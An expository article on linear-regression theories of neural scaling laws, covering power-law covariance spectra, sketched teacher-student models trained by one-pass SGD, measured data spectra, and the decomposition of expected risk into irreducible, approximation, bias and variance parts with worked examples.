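# Linear-regression models of neural scaling laws: power-law spectra, teacher weights and the four parts of expected risk

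## What are these linear models meant to explain?

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a trained neural network's test loss, its average error on examples outside the training data, to the network's size and the amount of training data. Size here means the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. In translation, language modelling, vision and speech, researchers have found that test loss falls roughly as a power law in both network size and amount of data, often across several orders of magnitude.

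A power law has the form y = c·x^(−p). Doubling x multiplies y by 2^(−p), whatever the value of x. Taking logarithms gives log y = log c − p·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −p on logarithmic axes. People usually recognize a power law by this line and read the exponent from its slope.

Researchers measure the exponents for real networks by training a series of models, plotting the losses and fitting the slope. With linear-regression models of scaling laws, theorists try to calculate the exponents instead. They replace the network with one of the simplest learners in statistics, assume that the data have a particular power-law structure, and derive how the error then depends on model size and sample size.

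### The empirical law

Most of this theory aims at one formula:

R(M,N) ≈ R* + c1·M^(−a1) + c2·N^(−a2)

R is the test loss, M the size of the model and N the number of training examples. The other symbols are positive constants that must be fitted to data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted this form to the final losses of a large set of language models. The result is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained based on it.

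R* is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model of English cannot predict every next word with certainty, so for text R* should equal the entropy of the language, which no amount of scale removes. The second term arises because a model of limited size does worse than the ideal predictor even after perfect training. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the third to training that stops short of convergence, after finitely many steps on a finite sample. This description combines two causes, too few steps and too little data, which the linear models will separate.

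The fitted exponents for language models are around a third, so loss falls slowly with scale. With a1 = 0.34, doubling the model's size reduces the second term by about a fifth, and halving that term requires a model nearly eight times as large.

If the model grows while the amount of data stays fixed, the second term shrinks toward zero and the loss plateaus at R* + c2·N^(−a2), which only more data can lower. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes the same plateaus in an older formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020. Under either formula, making the model larger can waste money but never raises the test loss.

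The form of the law has held up better than its constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partially reconstructed the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The published constants fit those data poorly, and a new fit using the same three terms gave different constants. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes test loss as falling smoothly and predictably as parameters, data and compute increase.

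### The variance puzzle

Statistical learning theory has its own account of test error, and it contains one more term. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, set the two side by side. The standard bound is

R(M,N) = R* + O(M^(−a1)) + O(N^(−a2)) + O(c(M)/N^(a3))

where O(·) means "at most a constant times". The second and third terms, the approximation error and the bias, match the two falling terms of the empirical law. The last is the variance. If two people train the same model on two different samples of the same size, they get two different results, because each fit has absorbed some of the accidents of its own sample. A model with more coefficients can absorb more accidents, so the complexity measure c(M) grows with M.

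For example, suppose the approximation error is M^(−0.5), the variance is M/N, and N is 10,000. Their sum is smallest near M = 290, at about 0.09. By M = 1,000 it is about 50% larger, and it keeps growing with M. So for a fixed dataset, increasing the model size past some point should increase the error. The fitted laws have no such turning point, which Lin and colleagues call a mystery.

An upper bound need not be attained, so a growing term in it proves little. Earlier theorists had proved upper bounds that do not grow with M, but only for models so large that the approximation error was negligible, which removes half of the scaling law. They also gave no lower bounds to show how tight their results were. Variance can hurt real networks too. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models,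 on Wikipedia text. With 100 million tokens and no repetition, wider networks always did better. When they cut the data to 5 million tokens and reused them, some wider networks overfitted and did worse. The question is therefore when the variance matters, and Lin and colleagues' answer is that a single pass through the data restrains the fit enough to keep the variance below the other terms.

### Regression, covariance and training

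Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of numbers x with a weighted sum, ⟨x, w⟩ = x1·w1 + x2·w2 + …, where w is the list of weights. The error of a prediction is usually measured by its square, (⟨x, w⟩ − y)². The average squared error over the data distribution, E(⟨x, w⟩ − y)², is the risk, the regression counterpart of test loss.

How hard the weights are to learn depends on the covariance of the inputs. For inputs that average zero, this is the matrix H whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xi·xj. Its eigenvectors are directions along which the data's components are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. For example, if two thermometers in the same room have readings scaled to variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalue is 1.9 for the direction in which both readings rise together and 0.1 for the direction in which one rises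 as the other falls.

Gradient descent starts from some weights, usually zero, and repeatedly moves them a small distance, set by the stepsize γ, in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With plentiful data, each step multiplies the remaining error in the weights along a direction of eigenvalue λ by (1 − γλ). For the thermometers with γ = 0.1, this factor is 0.81 along the strong direction and 0.99 along the weak one, so after twenty steps about 1.5% of the error remains along the strong direction and 82% along the weak one. Training therefore picks up strong directions early and weak directions late or never, and nearly everything that follows depends on this difference.

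Ridge regression has a similar effect because it penalises large weights, minimising the sum of squared errors plus p times the sum of squared weights, for some chosen p. With many examples, the solution keeps a share λ/(λ + p/N) of the true weight along each direction. If p/N = 0.1, it keeps 95% of the weight along the strong thermometer direction and half along the weak one. Statisticians call any such restraint on the fit regularisation, which is explicit in ridge regression and implicit in stopping gradient descent early.

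Plain gradient descent uses all N examples for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single example per step, so each step is noisy but takes 1/N of the computation. One-pass SGD uses each example once and then stops, so the number of steps equals the number of examples, and N in the scaling law measures training time as well as data. Large language models are typically trained for one pass or a few passes over their data, which is why most of the linear theory starts from this case.

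### The sketched teacher and student

In the model of Lin and colleagues, a rule called the teacher generates the labels, and a learner called the student is trained to recover them.

Each input x is a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with covariance H, and it may have infinitely many coordinates. The eigenvalues of H fall as a power law, λ_i = i^(−a), so there is always another, weaker direction to learn. The label is

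y = ⟨x, w*⟩ + noise

where w* holds the teacher weights and the noise has variance σ². The teacher weights are random too, with average sizes that an exponent b controls. No predictor can beat the noise, so σ² plays the part of R*.

The student receives only a sketch of the input, Sx, so that the model has a size M that can be varied. S is a random matrix with M rows and independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/M, so each of the M numbers in Sx is a random mixture of all the coordinates of x. The student fits M coefficients v and predicts ⟨v, Sx⟩, which is the same prediction that the full weight vector Sᵀv would give. A student of width M can therefore reach only an M-dimensional subspace of all possible weight vectors, and the teacher weights almost certainly lie outside it. Bordelon and colleagues, whose 2024 model has the same structure, call this mismatch the key ingredient behind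 most of the phenomena they study.

S is drawn once, before training, and never changes. The model therefore learns no features, and training only changes the weights on a fixed list of measurements.

Training is one-pass SGD from v = 0. For each new example (x, y), the update is

new v = v − γ·(⟨v, Sx⟩ − y)·Sx

The stepsize starts at γ and halves every N/log₂N steps. With a thousand examples, that makes about ten stages of a hundred steps each, and the small late steps average out noise from the early ones. The aim is to find how the risk of the final v depends on M and N. Lin and colleagues simulated this and fitted the three-term law to the results with the method Hoffmann and colleagues had used. The law fitted, and the exponents were within 0.1 of the calculated ones.

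### Why a linear model can stand in for a network

A network is anything but linear in its inputs. The case for the substitution is that a very wide one is nearly linear in the changes to its parameters. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, start from the first-order Taylor expansion of a network's output around its initial parameters θ₀:

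output(x) ≈ initial output(x) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter at the start of training. For a given x, it is a fixed list of features, and θ − θ₀ is the list of coefficients. Training the expanded network on squared error is therefore linear regression.

The expansion is accurate if the parameters barely move during training, which is the case in wide layers because each parameter needs to contribute only a little. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of n units on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the parameters shrank as 1/√n in the first and last layers and as 1/n in the layers between. The linear model matches the network exactly only at infinite width, but they also found close agreement at practical widths, including for a wide residual network, an architecture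 used in practice.

That covers an infinitely wide network, which corresponds to a student with every feature. For finite width, Bordelon and colleagues argue that the network's features are linear combinations of the infinite network's features and span a smaller space, so a projection matrix connects the two. They make this matrix random, although nobody generally knows what it looks like in a real network, because the mathematics is then tractable and because the student approaches the infinite network as it grows. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument. M counts trainable coefficients, so it corresponds to a network's parameter count, which in a deep network grows roughly as the square of the layer width.

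The larger reservation is that these models describe lazy training, whereas real networks move their parameters and build new features as they train. Bordelon and colleagues acknowledge that the lazy regime leaves this out, and they observed networks that learn features reaching better power laws than the linear theory predicts. The linear models can explain how power laws arise and how the terms of the risk compete, but whether their exponents carry over to a given network has to be measured.

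### From kernel learning curves to sketched regression

Earlier work on kernel regression had predicted such exponents from the data. Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed, often infinite set of features, which the user specifies through a similarity function between pairs of inputs. In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) ran it on two standard image collections. With N training examples, test error fell as about N^(−0.4) on handwritten digits and N^(−0.1) on small photographs, with the same exponents for two different kernels. They argued that N examples determine the target along roughly the N strongest feature directions, and that the error is the part of the target in the remaining directions. By measuring how fast that part shrinks as N grows, they predicted exponents of 0.36 and 0.07, respectively.

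Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the error along each eigendirection of the kernel at a finite number of training examples N. They applied it to wide neural networks through the correspondence between those networks and kernel regression. Their model had no size to vary. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, added a model size M by giving the student a projection of the teacher's features. They showed that with a power-law spectrum, the error follows a power law in N when M is infinite and in M when N is infinite. Maloney and colleagues then solved a related model with both N and M finite, for students trained to the optimum.

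Three 2024 papers added the training process to these models. Bordelon and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to follow the loss over time under gradient descent. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, used one-pass SGD and asked what model size is best for a given amount of computation. Lin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor and hold for finite M and N together. Such bounds are needed to draw firm conclusions about a term that grows with M.

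Later work has mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) allows several passes over the data, and *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) allows steps that average over batches of varying size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) models training on a mixture of sources by replacing the single power-law spectrum with several, one for each block of the data. The most important change for language models is to the loss, because they train on cross-entropy, which penalizes the model for assigning low probability to the right word, rather than on squared error. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) and *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (November 2026) extend the sketched model to cross-entropy.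 In the November paper, the approximation error is of order M^(1−b), as it is under squared error, but the terms give only the scale of the total risk and no longer add up to it exactly.

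## What do the power-law assumptions say, and do real data satisfy them?

The sketched teacher-student model rests on two assumptions about the data, and both are power laws. One describes the inputs, whose covariance has the eigenvalues

λ_i = i^(−a)

The spectral exponent a sets how fast the variance of the data falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones. The other power law describes the labels:

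λ_i·E[(w*_i)²] = i^(−b)

The left side is the amount that direction i adds to the variance of the labels. Apart from the noise, a label is the sum of the products x_i·w*_i. These products are uncorrelated, so their variances, λ_i·(w*_i)², add up to the label signal, the part of the label variance that a student could in principle predict. The target exponent b sets how fast these contributions shrink as i grows.

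Dividing one formula by the other gives the average squared weight, E[(w*_i)²] = i^(a−b). If b equals a, all weights have the same average squared size and the teacher is isotropic. If a = 2 and b = 2.5, the average squared weight along direction 100 is a tenth of that along direction 1, and if b = 1.5 it is ten times as large. With real data, both power laws would have constants in front, but these do not affect the exponents.

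### How much lies beyond direction k

A student that has learned only the k strongest directions lacks everything in the rest, so the quantity of interest is the sum of the remaining terms. An integral approximates it well:

sum of i^(−a) over all i > k ≈ k^(1−a)/(a − 1)

The input variance beyond direction k therefore falls as k^(1−a), and by the same calculation the label signal beyond k falls as k^(1−b). The variance exponent is a − 1 instead of a because the many weak directions beyond k add up. For a = 2, the shares of the total input variance beyond direction k are as follows.

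| k | Input variance | Label signal, b = 1.5 | Label signal, b = 2 | Label signal, b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 24% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7.6% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.002% |

For the same inputs, a student that has learned the first 100 directions perfectly still misses 7.6% of the signal if b = 1.5 but almost none if b = 2.5. A larger b therefore makes the target easier to learn.

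With b fixed at 2, raising a from 1.5 to 3 does not change the label signal beyond each direction, but it reduces the variance of the inputs along direction 100 from 0.001 to 0.000001. Gradient descent needs about 1/(γλ) steps to learn a direction with eigenvalue λ, so it needs a thousand times as many steps to learn direction 100 when a = 3.

### Why both exponents must exceed 1

We can group the directions into blocks that double in length: direction 1, directions 2 and 3, directions 4 to 7, and so on. From one block to the next, the number of eigenvalues doubles and each eigenvalue is multiplied by about 2^(−a), so the block's total is multiplied by about 2^(1−a). With a = 2, the total roughly halves with each block, so the sum over all blocks is finite. With a = 1, every block contributes about 0.7, so the sum grows without limit. The same argument applies to the label signal, with b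 in place of a.

If the input variance were infinite, training would fail at the first step. Lin and colleagues need a stepsize below a constant divided by the total variance of the sketched inputs, and no positive stepsize would meet that condition. If the label signal were infinite, the labels would have infinite variance, and a student that always predicts zero would have infinite error.

With finitely many directions, every sum is finite, so a can be smaller. Paquette and colleagues allow a below 1 in their 2024 model, provided that the number of input dimensions v stays within a constant multiple of the width, but they still require b above 1. When a is below 1, the stepsize must shrink as v^(a−1), so with a = 0.75 it halves when v grows sixteenfold.

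Lin and colleagues also worked out a borderline case, with eigenvalues of about 1/(i·log^a(i+1)). These eigenvalues have a finite sum only because a is above 1. The risk then falls as a power of log M and log N, which is slower than any power law, so a scaling law of the Chinchilla form needs a spectrum that decays faster than 1/i by some power of i.

### The same assumptions in other notations

Statisticians had similar assumptions long before anyone spoke of neural scaling laws. They call the one on the inputs the capacity condition and the one on the target the source condition. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, state them for two numbers α and r. Written out by direction, they are:

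- capacity: the sum of λ_i^(1/α) is finite
- source: the sum of λ_i·(w*_i)²/λ_i^(2r) is finite

The capacity condition limits how slowly the eigenvalues can fall. For λ_i = i^(−a), the terms are i^(−a/α), and their sum is finite when α is below a. The source condition divides the signal in each direction by a power of the eigenvalue, which penalizes signal in weak directions, more heavily for larger r. With the two power laws, the terms become i^(2ar−b), and their sum is finite when r is below (b − 1)/(2a). Defilippis and colleagues take spectra and targets at the edge of these limits, which gives a = α and b = 1 + 2αr.

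At r = 1/2, the source condition requires the squared teacher weights to have a finite sum, which means the target belongs to the kernel's own function space. Under the power laws, this happens when b > a + 1. An isotropic teacher has infinitely many weights of equal average size, so its target always falls outside that space, with r = (a − 1)/(2a). The theorem of Lin and colleagues for general targets covers 1 < b < a + 1, where the target is outside the space. For easier targets, their upper and lower bounds do not match.

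The conditions are weaker than the power laws, since a target with hardly any signal in weak directions also satisfies them. They are enough to prove an upper bound on the error. Caponnetto and De Vito found the best such bound for ridge regression in 2007, and for r up to 1 its rate is N^(−(b−1)/b) in the present notation. Proving a lower bound requires knowing how much signal is in the tail, so theorists assume the power laws hold as equalities.

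Nearly every paper in this literature uses its own notation. The last column below gives the values each paper would use for a = 2 and b = 2.5.

| Work | Width, sample size | a | b | For a = 2, b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | M, N | a | b | a = 2, b = 2.5 |
| Bahri and colleagues | P, D | 1 + α_K | 1 + α_K | none, since b always equals a |
| Maloney and colleagues | N, T | 1 + α | 1 + α | none, since b always equals a |
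| Bordelon and colleagues | N, P | their b | their a | b = 2, a = 2.5 |
| Defilippis and colleagues | p, n | α | 1 + 2αr | α = 2, r = 0.375 |
| Paquette and colleagues, 2024 | d, r | 2α | 2α + 2β | α = 1, β = 0.25 |

Bahri and colleagues and Maloney and colleagues draw all teacher weights with the same variance, which forces b = a. Bordelon and colleagues use the same two letters as Lin and colleagues but swap their meanings, so a formula copied from one paper into the other gives wrong exponents with no visible sign of error. Paquette and colleagues define their exponents on unsquared quantities, with input standard deviations j^(−α) and teacher weights j^(−β), so squaring doubles both exponents. Defilippis and colleagues give a similar dictionary in which the target's decay also refers to unsquared coefficients, so b is twice the value listed there. They use r for the source exponent, whereas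 Paquette and colleagues use it for the number of one-pass SGD steps, and therefore the sample size.

### Measured spectra

In principle, measuring a only requires computing the covariance matrix of many examples, sorting its eigenvalues, and plotting them against their rank on logarithmic axes. Maloney and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and WikiText. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and they turned each of its tokens into 768 numbers with the embedding table of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For both datasets, the eigenvalues followed a straight line from about the tenth onward and then dropped steeply toward zero.

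The drop occurs because the covariance of T examples has at most T nonzero eigenvalues, and the covariance of 768 inputs has at most 768. When Maloney and colleagues used more examples, the straight part grew longer until the number of examples reached the number of inputs. It also grew longer when they fixed the examples and kept more of the pixels or embedding components. They found no gap between a few strong directions and noise, which principal component analysis relies on, and concluded that these data have no natural cutoff between informative and uninformative directions.

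They describe the straight part as lasting for a few orders of magnitude. Counted in directions, it spans at most 2.5 orders for the photographs, from the 10th to the 3,072nd, and at most 1.9 for the text. Over such a short range, a power law is hard to tell from other slowly bending curves, such as a log-normal. Maloney and colleagues accept this and argue that an approximate power law is enough to produce scaling laws. The length of the range still matters, because in their model the scaling law breaks down once the width or the sample size exceeds the number of directions in the data. The text measurement is also limited because it describes single tokens in a fixed table, whereas a language model computes its features from whole passages.

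The fitted exponent also depends on which directions the fit includes. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) obtained a = 1.29 for CIFAR-10 from directions 1 to 100, and 1.35 for the same images in a comparison that used directions 11 to 200. The variance beyond direction k falls as k^(1−a), which is k^(−0.29) for the first fit and k^(−0.35) for the second. At k = 1,000 these equal 0.13 and 0.09.

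The linear theory is about a network's features, and raw pixels are only a stand-in for them. To get closer to those features, Bahri and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to various resolutions by pooling neighbouring pixels, then computed the kernels that random fully connected networks produce on them. The eigenvalues of these kernels also appeared to follow power laws.

There is less evidence on b, because estimating it requires the labels as well as the inputs. Bordelon and colleagues give one example where both power laws appear, a residual convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, which is a much larger image dataset modelled on CIFAR-10. The assumption b = a is mainly a convenience. Maloney and colleagues note that their model leaves out the eigenvectors, and therefore any tendency of real targets to line up with strong directions.

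Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Reach* that computing the kernel and its eigenvalues is typically infeasible for networks of the size used in scaling studies. They instead measured the spectral position, an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, each divided by their total and weighted by how much of the current error lies along its direction. It is near 1 when directions with large eigenvalues drive the learning and near 0 when directions with small eigenvalues do. Measuring it takes little computation because the squared length of the gradient, which is proportional to the drop in loss for a small step, is the product of the loss's sensitivity to the outputs, the outputs' sensitivity to the parameters, and the spectral position. They can compute the squared length and the two sensitivities from the gradients of individual examples, then divide to get the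 position.

They tested the method on very wide random-feature models with a known spectrum. For these models, the spectral position at the start of training should be proportional to the sum of i^(−2a) divided by the square of the sum of i^(−a). This ratio is a little over twice as large for a = 2 as for a = 1.5, and the measurements followed the formula. They then trained models of several sizes with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, some on short stories and some on predicting the next pixel of small images. The spectral position fell throughout training, and larger models reached lower values. Learning therefore moved from strong directions into weak ones, and larger models got further, as in the linear theory. But many shapes of spectrum could produce a falling average, and the measurement gives no value for a or b.

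### What features do to the spectrum

A network fits features that it computes from the inputs, so the theory requires those features to have a power-law spectrum too. Maloney and colleagues tested this on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the features were random linear combinations of the pixels, extra features did not lengthen the power law. At most 3,072 combinations of 3,072 pixels can be independent, so the additional eigenvalues were all zero. When they passed each combination through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, more features lengthened the power law, up to the limit set by the 15,000 images. This explains how a model can benefit from far more images than each image has pixels. The ReLU also made the exponent slightly smaller, which in their model makes the test loss fall more slowly.

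The sketched model avoids the limit by giving the inputs infinitely many directions from the start. The sketch is a linear map that randomly mixes these directions. Lin and colleagues proved that the power law survives this mixing. Except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in M, the jth eigenvalue of the sketched covariance SHSᵀ is within constant factors of j^(−a) for every j from 1 to M.

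A rough calculation shows why sketching doesn't change the spectrum's exponent. The strong directions are few compared with M, and the random sketch preserves them almost undistorted. The directions beyond the M-th have a total variance of about M^(1−a). The sketch spreads this roughly evenly over M features, so each feature direction receives about M^(−a), the same size as the M-th eigenvalue. The variance in the student's weakest directions therefore grows only by a constant factor.

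Paquette and colleagues (2026) extended this to features that are nonlinear functions of a sketch. They took Gaussian inputs with exponent a, mixed them randomly into M numbers, and applied a polynomial of degree p to each. The j-th eigenvalue of the resulting features is of order

(log^(p−1)(j+1)/j)^a

for j up to a constant times M/log^(p+1)(M). The remaining eigenvalues, which are the majority when M is large, also follow j^(−a), but the theorem pins them down only to within larger logarithmic factors. The exponent a is thus the same as that of the inputs. For p = 1 the formula gives back the result for linear sketches.

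Squaring is the simplest example of the nonlinear case. It produces products x_i·x_j with variances of about (i·j)^(−a). About X·log X pairs have i·j at most X, so the n-th largest variance comes from a pair with i·j of about n/log n and is about (log n/n)^a. The nonlinear map also lengthens the power law, because v inputs form about v² pairs. The theorem accordingly allows almost v^p features from v inputs.

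The logarithmic corrections can have a large effect in practice. For Gaussian inputs with a = 1.31 and polynomials of degree two or three, the fitted slope over directions 11 to 200 was between 1.06 and 1.17. A spectrum whose exponent is provably 1.31 can therefore look much flatter over the range that researchers typically measure. In this example, the estimate of a − 1 would be between 0.06 and 0.17 instead of 0.31.

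The theorem's assumptions of a polynomial activation and Gaussian inputs appear to matter less. In simulations with ReLU, which is not a polynomial, the feature spectrum followed the inputs' exponent over the strong directions. ReLU features also had nearly the same spectrum on CIFAR-10 images as on Gaussian data with the same covariance, with differences of a few percent at most. The theorem does not cover several layers in a row, but Paquette and colleagues found spectra close to power laws in every layer of three small image networks. Each random fully connected layer flattened the spectrum further, while the exponent stayed between 1.13 and 1.34 in a random ResNet-20, a residual network of 20 layers. Training also changed the exponents.

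### One proposed origin of the exponent

Bahri and colleagues relate a to the geometry of the data. Suppose the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold, a smooth, possibly curved surface that d coordinates describe locally. For example, photographs of a cup on a turntable have d = 1, because the angle determines the image, however many pixels it has. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives, then by a classical theorem its n-th eigenvalue is at most of order n^(−(1+t/d)).

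The argument is easiest on a d-dimensional torus, where every coordinate runs around a circle. If a kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, its eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and each eigenvalue is the strength of one wave in the kernel. A smooth kernel contains little of the high-frequency waves. If it has t derivatives, the strength at frequency f is at most of order f^(−(d+t)). About f^d waves have a frequency of f or less, so the n-th wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The n-th eigenvalue is therefore at most of order n^(−(d+t)/d), which is n^(−(1+t/d)).

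If the eigenvalues are as large as the theorem allows, then a = 1 + t/d. With t = 2, a manifold of dimension 4 gives a = 1.5 and one of dimension 20 gives a = 1.1, so data with more degrees of freedom have flatter spectra and are harder to learn. Data on a low-dimensional manifold can still have the long, gapless spectra of natural data. The photographs of the cup form a closed loop, but the loop bends through pixel space, so it extends in many directions.

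The theorem gives only an upper limit, and Bahri and colleagues assume that typical kernels attain it. The theorem does not predict an exponent for the pixel spectra above, because the kernel for an ordinary covariance is the inner product ⟨x, x'⟩. This kernel has infinitely many derivatives, so the limit holds for every t.

The experimental support is strongest where experimenters set the input dimension d themselves. Bahri and colleagues trained networks on labels from another network and varied d. The test loss fell as a power of sample size, with an exponent close to 4/d, as their theory predicts for a typical smooth target. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets, where d has to be estimated. The exponent did depend on the inputs, since adding noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect on it. Grouping the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories had no visible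 effect. In the linear model the exponent depends on b as well as a, so regrouping the labels probably left b about the same.

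## How is expected risk split into irreducible, approximation, bias and variance parts?

The exponents a and b describe the data and the target. To work out how they affect a trained student's risk, theorists split that risk into parts with different causes and calculate each part.

### The identity

Let R(w) be the risk of predicting with a full weight vector w, and let R_M(v) be the risk of a student of width M with coefficients v. Write min R and min R_M for the lowest values that these risks can take. Lin and colleagues start from

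R_M(v) = min R + (min R_M − min R) + (R_M(v) − min R_M)

The right side simplifies to the left side, so the identity holds for any student and any training method. The terms on the right are, in order, the irreducible risk, the approximation error and the excess risk.

The excess risk splits further because the risk is a quadratic function of v. Let v* be the coefficients of the best student. Its errors are uncorrelated with each of the M features, since otherwise a small change in the coefficients would reduce them. Moving from v* to v therefore adds only the average square of the change in prediction:

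R_M(v) − min R_M = (v − v*)ᵀ SHSᵀ (v − v*)

Here SHSᵀ is the sketched covariance. The trained coefficients v differ from one training sample to the next, so let v̄ be their average over all samples of size N. Writing v − v* as (v̄ − v*) + (v − v̄) produces a cross term that averages to zero. The expected excess risk is then

(v̄ − v*)ᵀ SHSᵀ (v̄ − v*) + E[(v − v̄)ᵀ SHSᵀ (v − v̄)]

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Chen and colleagues prove this exact form for one-pass SGD with batches of any size, and add another term when training reuses examples.

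| Part | Definition | Depends on | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible risk | min R | σ² | nothing further |
| Approximation error | min R_M − min R | M, sketch, spectrum, teacher weights | teacher weights |
| Bias | R_M(v̄) − min R_M | the same, plus N and the algorithm | training sample (inside v̄), teacher weights |
| Variance | E[R_M(v)] − R_M(v̄) | the same, plus N, the algorithm and σ² | training sample, teacher weights |

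Lin and colleagues average over the teacher weights because their power law describes the typical size of the weights, not any single draw. They do not average over the sketch. Their bounds hold for all sketches except a fraction that shrinks exponentially in M. This is more useful than a result about the average sketch, because anyone who trains one large network draws its starting parameters only once.

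### An example with two inputs

In a small example, the inputs x1 and x2 are independent Gaussians with variances 1 and 1/4. The teacher weights are (1, 1), so y = x1 + x2 + noise, where the noise has variance 0.5. The student predicts v(x1 − x2), where v is its only coefficient.

The irreducible risk is 0.5. The best coefficient is the covariance of the feature with the label divided by the variance of the feature, which is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. With this coefficient the student predicts 0.6x1 − 0.6x2, leaving an error of 0.4x1 + 1.6x2 before label noise. The approximation error is the variance of this remainder, 0.16·1 + 2.56·0.25 = 0.8. Most of it comes from x2, which has the wrong sign in the student's prediction.

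Suppose training returns a coefficient that averages 0.5 over many samples and has a variance of 0.02. The feature has variance 1.25, so the bias part of the risk is 1.25·(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.0125 and the variance part is 1.25·0.02 = 0.025. The expected risk is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.0125 + 0.025 = 1.3375. A student that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.75.

One-pass SGD gives almost exactly these numbers with fifty examples and a constant stepsize of 0.028. On average, each step multiplies the distance from 0.6 by 1 − 0.028·1.25 = 0.965. After fifty steps, 17% of the distance remains, so a coefficient that starts at zero reaches 0.499 on average. Its variance across samples is 0.020.

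Label noise causes only about 36% of that variance. Another 57% comes from the missing part of the signal, 0.4x1 + 1.6x2. For Gaussian inputs this part is independent of x1 − x2, so it affects the student exactly as label noise would. The remaining 7% arises because the size of each step depends on the sampled input. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, with Gaussian inputs, the student's problem is an ordinary regression whose noise variance is σ² plus the approximation error, a total of 1.3 in the example. A narrow student therefore has some variance even if the labels contain no noise. Widening it lowers this effective noise but adds coefficients that the noise can disturb.

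### Bounds for one-pass SGD

For students with many coefficients, Lin and colleagues bound the excess risk from both sides. Let μ_j be the eigenvalues of SHSᵀ, and let "signal" stand for the label signal. Let N_eff = N/log₂N, the length of one stage of the stepsize schedule. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed teacher, the bounds are

- expected excess risk ≤ C·[B + (3·signal + σ²)·D/N_eff]
- expected excess risk ≥ c·[B + σ²·D/N_eff]

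where C and c are constants. B is the bias. Each training example is new, so the average coefficients follow plain gradient descent on the true risk. If v*_j is the best student's coefficient along direction j and γ_t is the stepsize at step t, then

B = sum over j of μ_j·(v*_j)²·∏_t (1 − γ_t·μ_j)²

D is an effective number of directions. A direction counts as 1 if μ_j is at least 1/(γN_eff), and as (γN_eff·μ_j)² if μ_j is smaller, so a direction at half the threshold counts as a quarter. In classical statistics, the variance of a least-squares fit is roughly the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the sample size. The bounds have the same form with D in place of the number of coefficients, so directions along which training has barely moved the weights add little to the variance.

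The two bounds agree up to a constant factor only if the signal is at most a constant multiple of σ². In the example the signal is 1.25, so the factors in front of D/N_eff are 4.25 and 0.5, a ratio of 8.5. If the noise variance were 0.005, the ratio would be about 750 and the bounds would hardly constrain the variance. Part of this gap arises because the factor in the lower bound is initially σ² plus the approximation error, and Lin and colleagues drop the approximation error later in the proof. Keeping it would reduce the ratio of 750 to about 5, but it would not help for a very wide student with nearly noiseless labels, because the approximation error is then close to zero. For this reason, their scaling theorem assumes that σ² does not fall below some constant.

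### Other meanings of bias and variance

In most textbooks, bias compares the average trained model with the best possible predictor rather than with the best student. In the example, the average student predicts 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 and misses 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 of the target, so its textbook bias is 0.25 + 2.25·0.25 = 0.8125. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, prove that textbook bias is always the sum of the approximation error and an "estimation bias". In the linear models, the estimation bias is the bias defined above, so the sum in the example is 0.8 + 0.0125 = 0.8125.

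Other texts define bias and variance differently. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), statisticians use "bias" for the approximation error alone and "variance" for the whole excess risk. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines bias as the entire risk of the best student, including the irreducible part. The same student, with a risk of 1.3375, can therefore have four different biases, depending on the definition.

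| What "bias" refers to | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average student against best student | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| Average student against best possible predictor | 0.8125 | 0.025 |
| Approximation error alone | 0.8 | 0.0375 |
| Whole risk of the best student | 1.3 | 0.0375 |

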